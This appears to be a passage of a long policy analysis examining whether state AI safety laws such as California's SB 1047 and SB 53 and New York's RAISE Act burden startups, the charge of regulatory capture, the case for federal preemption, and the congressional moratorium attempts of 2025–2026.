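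Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, adopted the phrase on July 5. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called it "our term for tech startups" and named bad government policy as the greatest threat to them. They gave six examples:

- Regulatory agencies use investigations and prosecutions to hobble new industries, such as blockchain.
- The agencies are starting to do the same to AI.
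- They press banks to cut off startups they disfavor.
- They block large companies from buying startups.
- The federal government favors incumbents when it buys technology, especially for defense and intelligence.
- The government has proposed a tax on unrealized capital gains, the rise in value of assets that the owner has not yet sold.

Only one of the six complaints is about AI, and its target is regulatory agencies, not state legislatures. None mentions AI safety. One is explicitly about cryptocurrency, one is about mergers, one is about tax, and the one about banks is a complaint that crypto companies often make. The agenda does not mention SB 1047, although the firm had been campaigning against the bill for more than two weeks.

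The two investment firms used the phrase somewhat differently. In *Testimony of Garry Tan* (Tan, 2025), Tan warned a Senate antitrust subcommittee that the unchecked power of large technology companies had limited innovation and harmed consumers. Andreessen and Horowitz objected when regulators stopped those companies from buying startups. Blocking such a purchase may preserve a competitor, but it also denies the startup's investors one of the usual ways to cash out.

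### The argument step by step

Applied to AI safety bills, the argument has four steps:

1. Obeying a regulation has fixed costs, such as hiring a lawyer or paying an auditor.
2. A fixed cost weighs more on a small company than on a large one.
3. The bills affect small companies, either directly or through the models they build on.
4. The bills therefore protect incumbents from competition.

The claims about cost are sound. A law that costs every company $1 million a year takes 10 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 million and 0.01 percent from one that earns $10 billion. Matt Perault, Andreessen Horowitz's head of AI policy, illustrated the point from his own career in the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025). He said that Meta's policy team grew from a couple of dozen people at most to several hundred while he worked there. The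 startups he now works with may not even have a general counsel. He also described a human rights assessment at Facebook that required employees to arrange meetings, find documents and explain the company's procedures to the assessors.

However, most of Perault's examples come from other kinds of law. He worried about rules that make a company classify its product by risk or assess how customers might misuse it, as the European Union's AI Act does. A state law on hiring software can impose duties like these on a company of any size. Of the three catastrophic-risk bills, only SB 1047 required a yearly audit, and only from developers of the largest models.

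Perault proposed regulating harmful uses of AI instead of the development of models. He called regulating development "a tax on math". He argued that laws on consumer protection, civil rights and competition already cover many harmful uses, so new rules might often be unnecessary. But rules on use apply to every company that sells or deploys AI, including startups, while a rule on the largest models exempts most of them. If the only aim were to spare small companies, a law limited to the largest models would do that better than a law on uses.

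In its letter, Y Combinator went further and claimed that SB 1047 would apply to small companies directly. It warned that courts could easily extend the bill to "pedestrian software". Wiener replied that the thresholds for computing power and cost ruled this out. He was right about the text at the time, although earlier versions had given startups more reason to worry. He said that his wish to spare them had led to several amendments, including the requirement that a covered model cost at least $100 million to train.

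According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered anyone who adapted a covered model using at least 3×10^25 computing operations, whatever the cost. As computing became cheaper, that rule could eventually have applied to a startup. The final text prevented this by setting a minimum cost of $10 million.

### A startup that spends $2 million

Suppose a startup spends $2 million on computing power to fine-tune a large open model (train it further for a particular purpose). SB 1047's main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of about $1 million per 10^24 operations. At that price, the startup can buy 2×10^24 operations.

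| | The startup | SB 1047, final text: threshold for adapting a covered model | SB 53: threshold for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations the company itself uses | About 2×10^24 | At least 3×10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Spending on computing power | $2 million | More than $10 million | No test |
| Developer's duties for the startup | | None | None |

To count as a developer under SB 1047, the startup would have had to meet thresholds for both computing power and spending. It would have reached only one-fifteenth of the first and one-fifth of the second, so it would not have needed a safety protocol, shutdown mechanism or audit. The blogger thezvi notes in *Guide to SB 1047* that some whistleblower protections would still have applied.

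SB 53 gives the same result. The law also counts the computing power used in the original training when deciding whether an adapted model is a frontier model, so the startup's product may be one. But the text that AGORA reproduces defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The startup has used one-fiftieth of it, so it does not have to publish even the short report required of smaller frontier developers.

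The assumed price hardly matters. If computing were ten times cheaper, $2 million would buy 2×10^25 operations, which is still below both laws' thresholds.

The direct argument works better for young companies that train very large models from scratch. Perault pointed out that AI startups often raise large sums early, because computing power and talent are expensive, and so can look bigger than they are. Under SB 1047, a company with 30 employees and a $150 million training run would have had the same duties as Google. Those duties would have been a real burden for 30 people, but a company that can spend $150 million on one model can probably also pay for a safety plan and an auditor. SB 53 exempts such a company from most of the duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

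Kevin Frazier, the podcast's host, raised a different concern, that a startup may avoid growing past a threshold. This probably matters little under SB 53, because the extra paperwork required above $500 million in revenue is minor compared with the benefit of earning that much.

### The burden through other companies' models

A law can also hurt startups that it does not apply to. Many startups build on open-weight models. According to an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), these models let startups use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying the leading developers' prices. If a law makes developers reluctant to publish their models, startups may have to buy access to closed ones, sometimes from companies they compete with, which would benefit incumbents.

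SB 1047 carried this risk because the company that trained the original model in the example above would have kept some responsibility for the startup's version. The California Legislature's final, enrolled bill counted a copy combined with other software as a "covered model derivative", which would include nearly any commercial product built on a model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta had warned that the bill would discourage it from releasing models.

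The size of this effect is unknown because the bill never came into force. It would have applied only to models above both thresholds, and startups could have kept using smaller or older open models. But a startup that needed the newest open model to compete with a large company would have had good reason to object.

The indirect burden is much smaller under SB 53, because developers are not liable for what others do with copies of their models. In July 2026, more than six months after the law took effect, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed the letter in support of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Signing a letter is easier than releasing a model, but nothing in the list of signatories suggests that California's law had turned large developers against open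 weights. Their support also makes it harder to treat open models as a startup cause.

Falling computing prices create another indirect problem. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so becoming a frontier developer gets cheaper as computing does. If computing prices halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years and about $6 million in eight. More startups would then cross the law's threshold unless the legislature updated it in time.

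For a startup in this position, the duties would be modest. It would have to publish basic facts with each new model, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, report serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the minimums of $100 million and $10 million would have risen with inflation, so cheaper computing would have moved models out of the law instead of bringing startups into it. That would have protected small companies but reduced safety somewhat.

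SB 53's opening findings give startups a better reason for concern. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The exemption for smaller companies therefore reflects the legislature's view of the technology in 2025. Founders can reasonably worry that a later law may cover them, although that is an argument against the later law rather than against SB 53.

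### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules work to their advantage. Andreessen and Horowitz described incumbents who use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". The charge against large AI laboratories is that they exaggerate the dangers of their technology to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

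The suspicion had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, and a licensing system could easily keep newcomers out. But none of the three state bills required a license, and OpenAI opposed both of California's. BNN Bloomberg (2024) lists Altman among the powerful figures who "lampooned" SB 1047.

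David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described his own fears about AI.

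Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered in a public statement a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said that Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups. He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

Amodei was right about the exemption, except that smaller frontier developers have some light duties. Anthropic could still have been acting out of self-interest, since it stood to gain from a law that made competitors publish what it already published. But SB 53 places its strictest requirements on large competitors such as Google and OpenAI, so it may help Anthropic without hurting any startup.

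The other half of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the wave of state regulation, is hard to defend. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the American Innovators Network (2026), a lobbying group that opposes many of them. Few dealt with catastrophic risk. Anthropic had reservations about two of the most prominent bills that did, California's SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and safety advocates had a much larger part than Anthropic in writing SB 1047.

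Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which also counts against the capture theory, because they should have welcomed a bill that protected incumbents. A defender of the theory could answer that large companies resist a bill in public while shaping it in private. Industry may have helped to soften SB 53, but a softer law is easier for newcomers to comply with too.

Sacks returned to the subject in September 2026, after leaders of the large laboratories had called for slower development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to keep AI developers in check. He said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic", in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI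 developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

The capture charge is stronger against government approval than it was against SB 53. Waiting for approval takes time and money, and a company with a model already on the market gains when a challenger has to wait. Still, Sacks's alternative, product liability, is not obviously better for startups. It has no revenue threshold, so an injured customer can sue a company of five people. It also conflicts with what Andreessen Horowitz wanted in 2024, when Midha asked for no liability at the model level.

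Some people who want stronger regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, AI still needs rules despite the danger of regulatory capture, but companies should not write them.

### Whom the phrase represents

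Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator make money when the startups they fund succeed, so they have a real interest in those companies' welfare, but what suits an investor may not suit a startup. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, thinks the phrase "Little Tech" mainly serves the investors. In *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) argues that Andreessen Horowitz wants little regulation of crypto and AI because it has invested in both. He writes that the firm opposes large technology companies only when they compete with its startups, and is happy to sell startups to them.

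The agenda's complaints about mergers and capital gains support Karpf, since both matter at least as much to investors as to founders. But founders also profit when a large company buys their startup, and an interested party can make a valid argument. Karpf also distinguishes between the two firms, telling Gazetteer SF that Tan "does earnestly believe" that funding startups and leaving them alone makes the world better.

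Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, both of which train models at the scale these bills were meant to regulate. According to its policy page, it has issued joint policy proposals for AI startups with Microsoft. These ties give the firm reasons unrelated to startups to oppose the bills, but they do not determine every position, since Musk supported SB 1047.

Startups did not all agree either, and small technology firms were among SB 1047's early supporters. Y Combinator's letter against the bill had more than 140 signatures, while Tan put the firm's community at 11,000 founders. Y Combinator said that the letter had come together in less than 48 hours, so founders who didn't sign it did not necessarily disagree with it, and little is known about what most of them thought. Nichole Rocha, a technology policy consultant who followed the bill closely, still considered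 the campaign particularly influential, according to BNN Bloomberg.

In April 2025 the two investment firms founded the American Innovators Network, a permanent lobby for Little Tech. The other founding partners were Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph, three startups in which Andreessen Horowitz had invested. The network's first director, Vanessa Day, had advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, according to Axios (2025). In the network's launch statement, Lowe said that "six or so huge companies" should not dictate policy in Washington and the states.

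According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the network soon sent New York legislators a memo opposing the RAISE Act and two other bills, one on AI developers' ethics and reporting and one on disclosing training data. The memo warned that educators and groups that help victims of domestic violence could face legal trouble for using AI, and that students could come under rules meant for companies like OpenAI. The RAISE Act could not have had these effects, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. At most, the warnings were relevant to the other two bills. By grouping all three together, the network made the RAISE Act look like a danger to people it did not affect.

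State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill on ethics and reporting, said she had not seen a single bill that the industry was truly willing to support. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said the loudest voices in technology had also funded Trump's campaign.

By April 2026 the network listed 31 partners. Andreessen Horowitz appears twice, once under its own name and once through its startup program Speedrun. Most of the others are small companies, but the label "Little Tech" has no upper limit on size. One partner is Scale AI, which prepares data for training models and sold a 49 percent stake to Meta, one of the largest incumbents, for more than $14 billion in June 2025.

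Other partners fit the "Little Tech" label well and have good reason to follow state legislation. Slingshot AI makes a mental health product, and several states have written laws on chatbots that offer such support. Its general counsel said that decisions in Congress and the states would determine whether companies like it could grow. The cost of obeying many different state laws is a practical problem for such a company, but the laws that cause it have little to do with catastrophic risk.

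In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the American Innovators Network also promised to mobilize supporters in all 50 states to ask their senators for a temporary pause on state AI regulation. A pause would have helped startups like Slingshot, and it would also have freed Google, Meta and OpenAI from state safety rules that did not apply to most startups.

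## Federal preemption and the case for one national rule

The pause the American Innovators Network wanted is one of several ways the federal government can stop states from enforcing their AI laws. The best known is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law. The industry argues that one national rule is better than a patchwork of state rules. This argument has some merit for chatbots and other consumer products, where state laws differ a good deal, but it is weak for the catastrophic-risk laws, which are few and nearly identical.

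### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even where a state's own laws provide otherwise. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a guide for Congress, describe the main forms:

- Express preemption occurs when a federal statute spells out which state laws it displaces. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
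- Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude states have no room to add rules. Nuclear safety is one such field.
- Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

For each form of preemption, courts ask what Congress intended. They have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state health and safety laws unless it makes that intent clear, but the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. An express preemption clause does not rule out field or conflict preemption, so a federal AI law could displace more state law than its text lists.

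Federal law can act as a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which does not. If Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, recommends the Clean Air Act as a model because it sets a national baseline and lets states go further. Even under that Act, California's stricter vehicle standards depended on a federal waiver.

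Washington has other means of acting against state laws, and most of them put no federal rule in their place.

| Measure | What happens to a stricter state law | Does a federal rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal floor | It stays in force | Yes |
| Federal ceiling | It loses its force | Yes |
| Moratorium | The state cannot enforce it for a fixed period | Not necessarily |
| Condition on federal grants | It stays in force, but the state may lose money | No |
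| Lawsuit under the Commerce Clause | It falls if a court finds it unconstitutional | No |
| Executive order | It stays in force | No |

The House's 2025 moratorium would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, notes that the moratorium exempted laws that help companies adopt AI and laws that apply to all technologies alike. Such a moratorium works much like express preemption, since a federal statute overrides state law, but Congress offered no safety rules in return.

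A grant condition lets a state keep its AI laws if it gives up the money. The Senate's version of the moratorium, and later President Trump's executive order of December 2025, used money from a $42.45 billion broadband program as leverage. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) quotes two commentators who pointed out that small conservative states need this money, while California and New York can do without it. The threat is therefore weakest against the first two states to pass catastrophic-risk laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found no simple relationship by mid-2026 between the broadband money a state stood to receive and whether it had passed AI laws that year.

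### Lawsuits and executive orders

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not unduly burden that commerce even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Andreessen Horowitz used the doctrine to argue against SB 1047 in 2024 and expanded the argument in September 2025. The Center for American Progress traces the legal theory in Trump's order to the firm.

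Two Supreme Court cases matter most here. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court upheld a California law on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although farmers in other states raise almost all of those pigs. Bullock reads the decision as saying that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favors local businesses over out-of-state ones, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't do. The firm's side prefers *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. To use *Pike* against the RAISE Act, a judge would have to find that the law does little for safety. Bullock thinks courts will leave that judgment to legislatures, and he is probably right, especially now that Hochul's amendments have made the law's burden light.

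An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a statute, so it cannot displace state law. Trump's order told the Justice Department to sue states and the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money, but Bullock writes that it does not and could not preempt any state AI law. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the order gives the Justice Department no new legal powers. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, said much the same, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

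Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation only with authority from Congress. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act could be "impliedly preempted". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

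An order can still influence states without voiding their laws. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case. Colorado replaced the act with a milder one before any court ruled on whether the original was constitutional. But the lawsuit was not the only cause, since the state's governor had wanted changes since 2024.

### The patchwork argument

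Trump has demanded one federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes him. The full argument has five premises:

1. States are passing many AI laws, and those laws conflict.
2. Compliance costs rise with the number of laws.
3. Frontier models are interstate by nature, because a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere.
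4. One state should not set policy for the whole country.
5. Congress can write a better rule.

The usual evidence for the first premise is that states proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. The number is accurate, but few of the bills became law, and very few of those laws bind frontier developers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, gives the year's final figures in its review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

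| State AI bills in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 1,208 |
| Enacted | 144 |
| Enacted, with specific duties for private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Enacted, on the safety of frontier models | 2 |

The two frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, represent about one in 600 of the bills introduced. Almost half of the 144 new laws concern deepfakes, and another third either apply only to government agencies or impose no requirements. According to its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState counts anything related to AI, including study groups, school budgets and self-driving cars. It also counts many New York bills twice, because legislators introduce the same bill in both chambers.

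Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the bills while Congress was debating the moratorium. In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, he estimated that about 40 percent were not really about AI and that about 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on developers, which would leave roughly 60 bills in 1,000. He doubted that more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier development, and expected most of those to fail. His estimates are rough, but Dean Ball, one of the bills' best-known critics and then a White House official, broadly agreed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites him as saying that only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

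David Sacks said in March 2026 that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions". *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, tested this claim by examining 276 state AI laws from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulated companies that develop or use AI. Hayden also found that the states had similar concerns, such as safety and transparency.

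These counts somewhat understate the burden on frontier developers, because the same companies also sell products that other laws cover. By Brennen's count, states passed 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, and the details vary. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup policy group Engine, describes an Oregon law that lets individuals sue and a Tennessee law that makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support. Tennessee's courts can order a company to retrain or shut down a model that breaks the law. The Tennessee law is the best evidence for a patchwork, since a company cannot easily train a separate model for one state. But it does not address catastrophic risk, and preempting SB 53 would not remove it.

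### How much the second law adds

The second premise is true when state laws differ, but a law that copies another state's adds much less compliance work. New York's amended RAISE Act largely copies California's SB 53, so a company that complies with SB 53 has already done most of the work the RAISE Act requires.

New York's extra duties, such as registering with the new state office and reporting incidents faster, don't contradict California's law. A company can satisfy both reporting deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Complying with both laws mainly adds a second set of filings, which is a small expense for companies this large.

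In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law. According to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, the law mirrors the other two but also requires outside audits. Engine says these will begin in 2028. An audit costs more than filing a registration form, but a company needs only one set of audits as long as no other state requires a different kind. Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers.

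The patchwork argument is therefore stronger as a prediction than as a description of these laws. New York's office can write further rules, California's legislature can change its definitions, and other states could demand audits of their own. Complying with ten different state audit standards would be expensive even for Google. Supporters of preemption can reasonably want to prevent this, though it hasn't happened yet.

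In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth. It covers state AI laws in general and doesn't measure what frontier developers spend to comply with SB 53.

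### Interstate models and national policy

Frontier models are interstate products. States can still regulate them, as the pork case shows, but one state's rule can affect everyone, to a degree that depends on the rule. A company can adapt some features to each state, such as age checks or warnings. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that courts increasingly recognize this ability, which weakens the claim that state laws burden national commerce. But a company cannot adapt a model's training in the same way, so SB 1047, which would have imposed duties before training began, would have affected users in every state. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents, and a company can publish the same ones for the whole country.

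The complaint that one state sets national policy also conflicts with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If New York and Illinois follow California, the result is close to a common standard. OpenAI, which had opposed both of California's bills, evidently found that result acceptable. It endorsed the Illinois bill and described the process as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that others follow.

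A democratic objection remains, because people in Texas cannot vote for California's legislators. This was a serious objection to SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market everywhere. It has less force against SB 53, whose main effect on Texans is to let them read safety reports that a company might not otherwise have published.

### Whether Congress would do better

Congress has the advantage of being able to bind every developer in the country. Adkins and colleagues note that supporters of preemption often cite the expertise of federal agencies. That expertise matters for weapons risks, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

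Congress has a poor record of passing AI laws. Members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed none, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, a public policy school. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, but by December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier models. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

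Alvarez partly blames industry, arguing that companies that complain of a patchwork have often fought federal bills, especially on privacy, that would have given them a single standard. Her evidence on privacy is a reason to doubt the industry's promises, but it doesn't prove that the same companies would fight a federal AI law.

Defenders of state law also value the states as testing grounds. Colorado's 2024 act supports their argument. It placed broad duties on companies that use AI for important decisions, but most other states declined to copy it and Colorado itself abandoned it. SB 53 has fared better. States can learn from such trials what a law costs and whether companies' reports are informative, but they can't easily learn whether it prevents catastrophes, which are so rare that a state with a bad law would probably look as safe as a state with a good one.

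The most serious risk is that Congress blocks state laws while putting little or nothing in their place. Alvarez observes that large language models did not exist ten years before the moratorium debate, so a ten-year freeze would have kept states from responding to changes that nobody could foresee. Even if Congress could write a better rule than the states, that would justify displacing state laws only once it has written one, not suspending them in the hope that it will.

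### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

Many people who worry about AI's dangers would accept preemption on the right terms. Haykel, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, said that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could spare smaller companies high compliance costs. He objected to the 2025 moratorium because it would have removed state protections without comparable federal ones. Alvarez wanted any preemption to come with "meaningful and enforceable federal protections", and preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic, which had said in 2025 that a federal law would be better than SB 53, later argued that courts should interpret preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor.

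The scope and duration of preemption also matter. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would have preempted state rules on the development of AI models, but only for three years. Jung notes that states could have kept their laws on how people deploy and use AI. A time limit protects states against a federal rule that becomes outdated, and it gives the industry a reason to ask Congress for a new one. One safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

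The same two members then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which offered more in return for preemption. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires audits, so the federal bill would be stricter than both on that point. Developers would no longer face new state rules on the same subjects, but the bill would leave in place general laws, protections for minors and state rules for users of AI.

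Safety advocates have good reason to consider such a trade, but it would make them dependent on federal enforcement. If an administration chose not to enforce the audits, California could not require its own. A floor would avoid this danger, and in November 2026 Trahan proposed turning the bill's ceiling into one. But a floor would take away most of what the industry wants from a federal law, because companies would have to follow both the national rule and any stricter state rule. A floor would also require deciding which state laws are stricter, which is hard when, for example, a state sets a faster deadline for incident reports but requires no audit.

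## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

From May 2025 onward, Republican leaders in Washington tried several times to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They twice tried and failed to attach a moratorium to an unrelated bill. President Trump then issued an executive order. It could not cancel any state law, but within months the White House had stalled a safety bill in Utah and the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado. By December 2026, the politics had changed so much that the three main frontier AI bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in force.

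### What the industry asked for

The industry asked for preemption before Congress took up the idea. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and large AI companies and their trade associations responded by calling for a federal override of state AI laws. According to Alvarez, they then lobbied for the moratorium. Her think tank opposed the moratorium, but the submissions are in a public database, so readers can check the order of events without relying on her.

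Some smaller AI firms also complained to the White House about the cost of obeying different state laws. Alvarez concedes that their complaints may have a basis but argues that large companies stood to gain at least as much. Investors joined in that spring through the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had just founded.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea of a moratorium at a hearing in May 2025. Some prominent technology leaders welcomed it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

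### The House moratorium

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Republicans put the ban in the budget reconciliation bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need, so Republicans could enact the ban without any Democratic votes.

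The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI, because taxes and spending received far more attention, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Before the vote, Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee blocked her. Republicans softened the text slightly after talking to consumer protection groups. They exempted state laws with criminal penalties so that states could still prosecute people who use AI to make sexual images of children.

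Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that the moratorium would help small companies rather than Big Tech. He also blamed state legislatures for obstructing Congress, saying that states with their own privacy laws felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and resisted a federal one. He expected the same to happen with AI. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, wanted "a time out" for a national debate. He pointed out that Europe would not let its member states regulate AI separately. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since the European Union had already passed its own AI law.

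Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused the moratorium's supporters of giving technology companies "blanket immunity", but a year later she wrote a bill with Obernolte.

### The Senate's rewrites

A reconciliation bill may contain only provisions that affect the federal budget, and the Senate parliamentarian advises on what qualifies. A ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the budget by itself, so Cruz tied it to the federal broadband program, which pays states to extend internet service.

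Readers disagreed about what Cruz's first text, released on June 5, would do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) described it as a condition on broadband subsidies, as did Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Alvarez thought it mentioned the subsidies only in passing and would have bound every state. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz made the connection to the subsidies more explicit. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium since May, then negotiated a shorter version with him.

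| | House bill, May 22 | First Senate text, June 5 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| States bound | All | States that take broadband money, though Alvarez read it as all | States that take part of a new $500 million fund |
| State criminal laws | Exempt | Not exempt | No separate exemption |
| Child safety and performers' rights | No specific exemption | No specific exemption | Exempt if the law places no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

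Under the compromise text in the Congressional Record (2025), a state that accepted any of the new $500 million would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws for five years. If it kept enforcing them, federal officials could have taken back broadband grants, and the text did not limit this to grants from the new fund. The new fund averaged about $10 million per state, while the whole program averaged roughly $850 million. A state could therefore have put a large grant at risk by accepting a small one, though it could also have refused the new money and kept enforcing its laws.

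The exemptions were also uncertain. Tennessee had passed a law to protect singers from AI copies of their voices, and the compromise listed such rights among its exceptions. But a company could still have argued that Tennessee's law burdened AI disproportionately, and someone would have had to decide this for each state law. Blackburn withdrew her support within a day. She said on the Senate floor that the language had problems, and that states had protected children and performers while Congress failed to pass its own bills.

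### Who opposed the moratorium

Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, while others objected to risking popular internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

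The moratorium drew so many opponents because it covered so many laws. PolitiFact found that most of the AI laws states had enacted concerned subjects such as health care, government, crime, employment, elections and the courts. Texas, a conservative state, bans political deepfakes close to elections. Utah had just expanded its law on child sexual abuse material to include AI-generated images, and Alvarez warned that the Senate's text could override it.

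Safety advocates were one of many groups that opposed the moratorium. When the House passed its bill, no state had a catastrophic-risk law for it to override, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still pending.

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, was an exception among state leaders. He publicly supported the ten-year moratorium, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes, although his attorney general opposed it.

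### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

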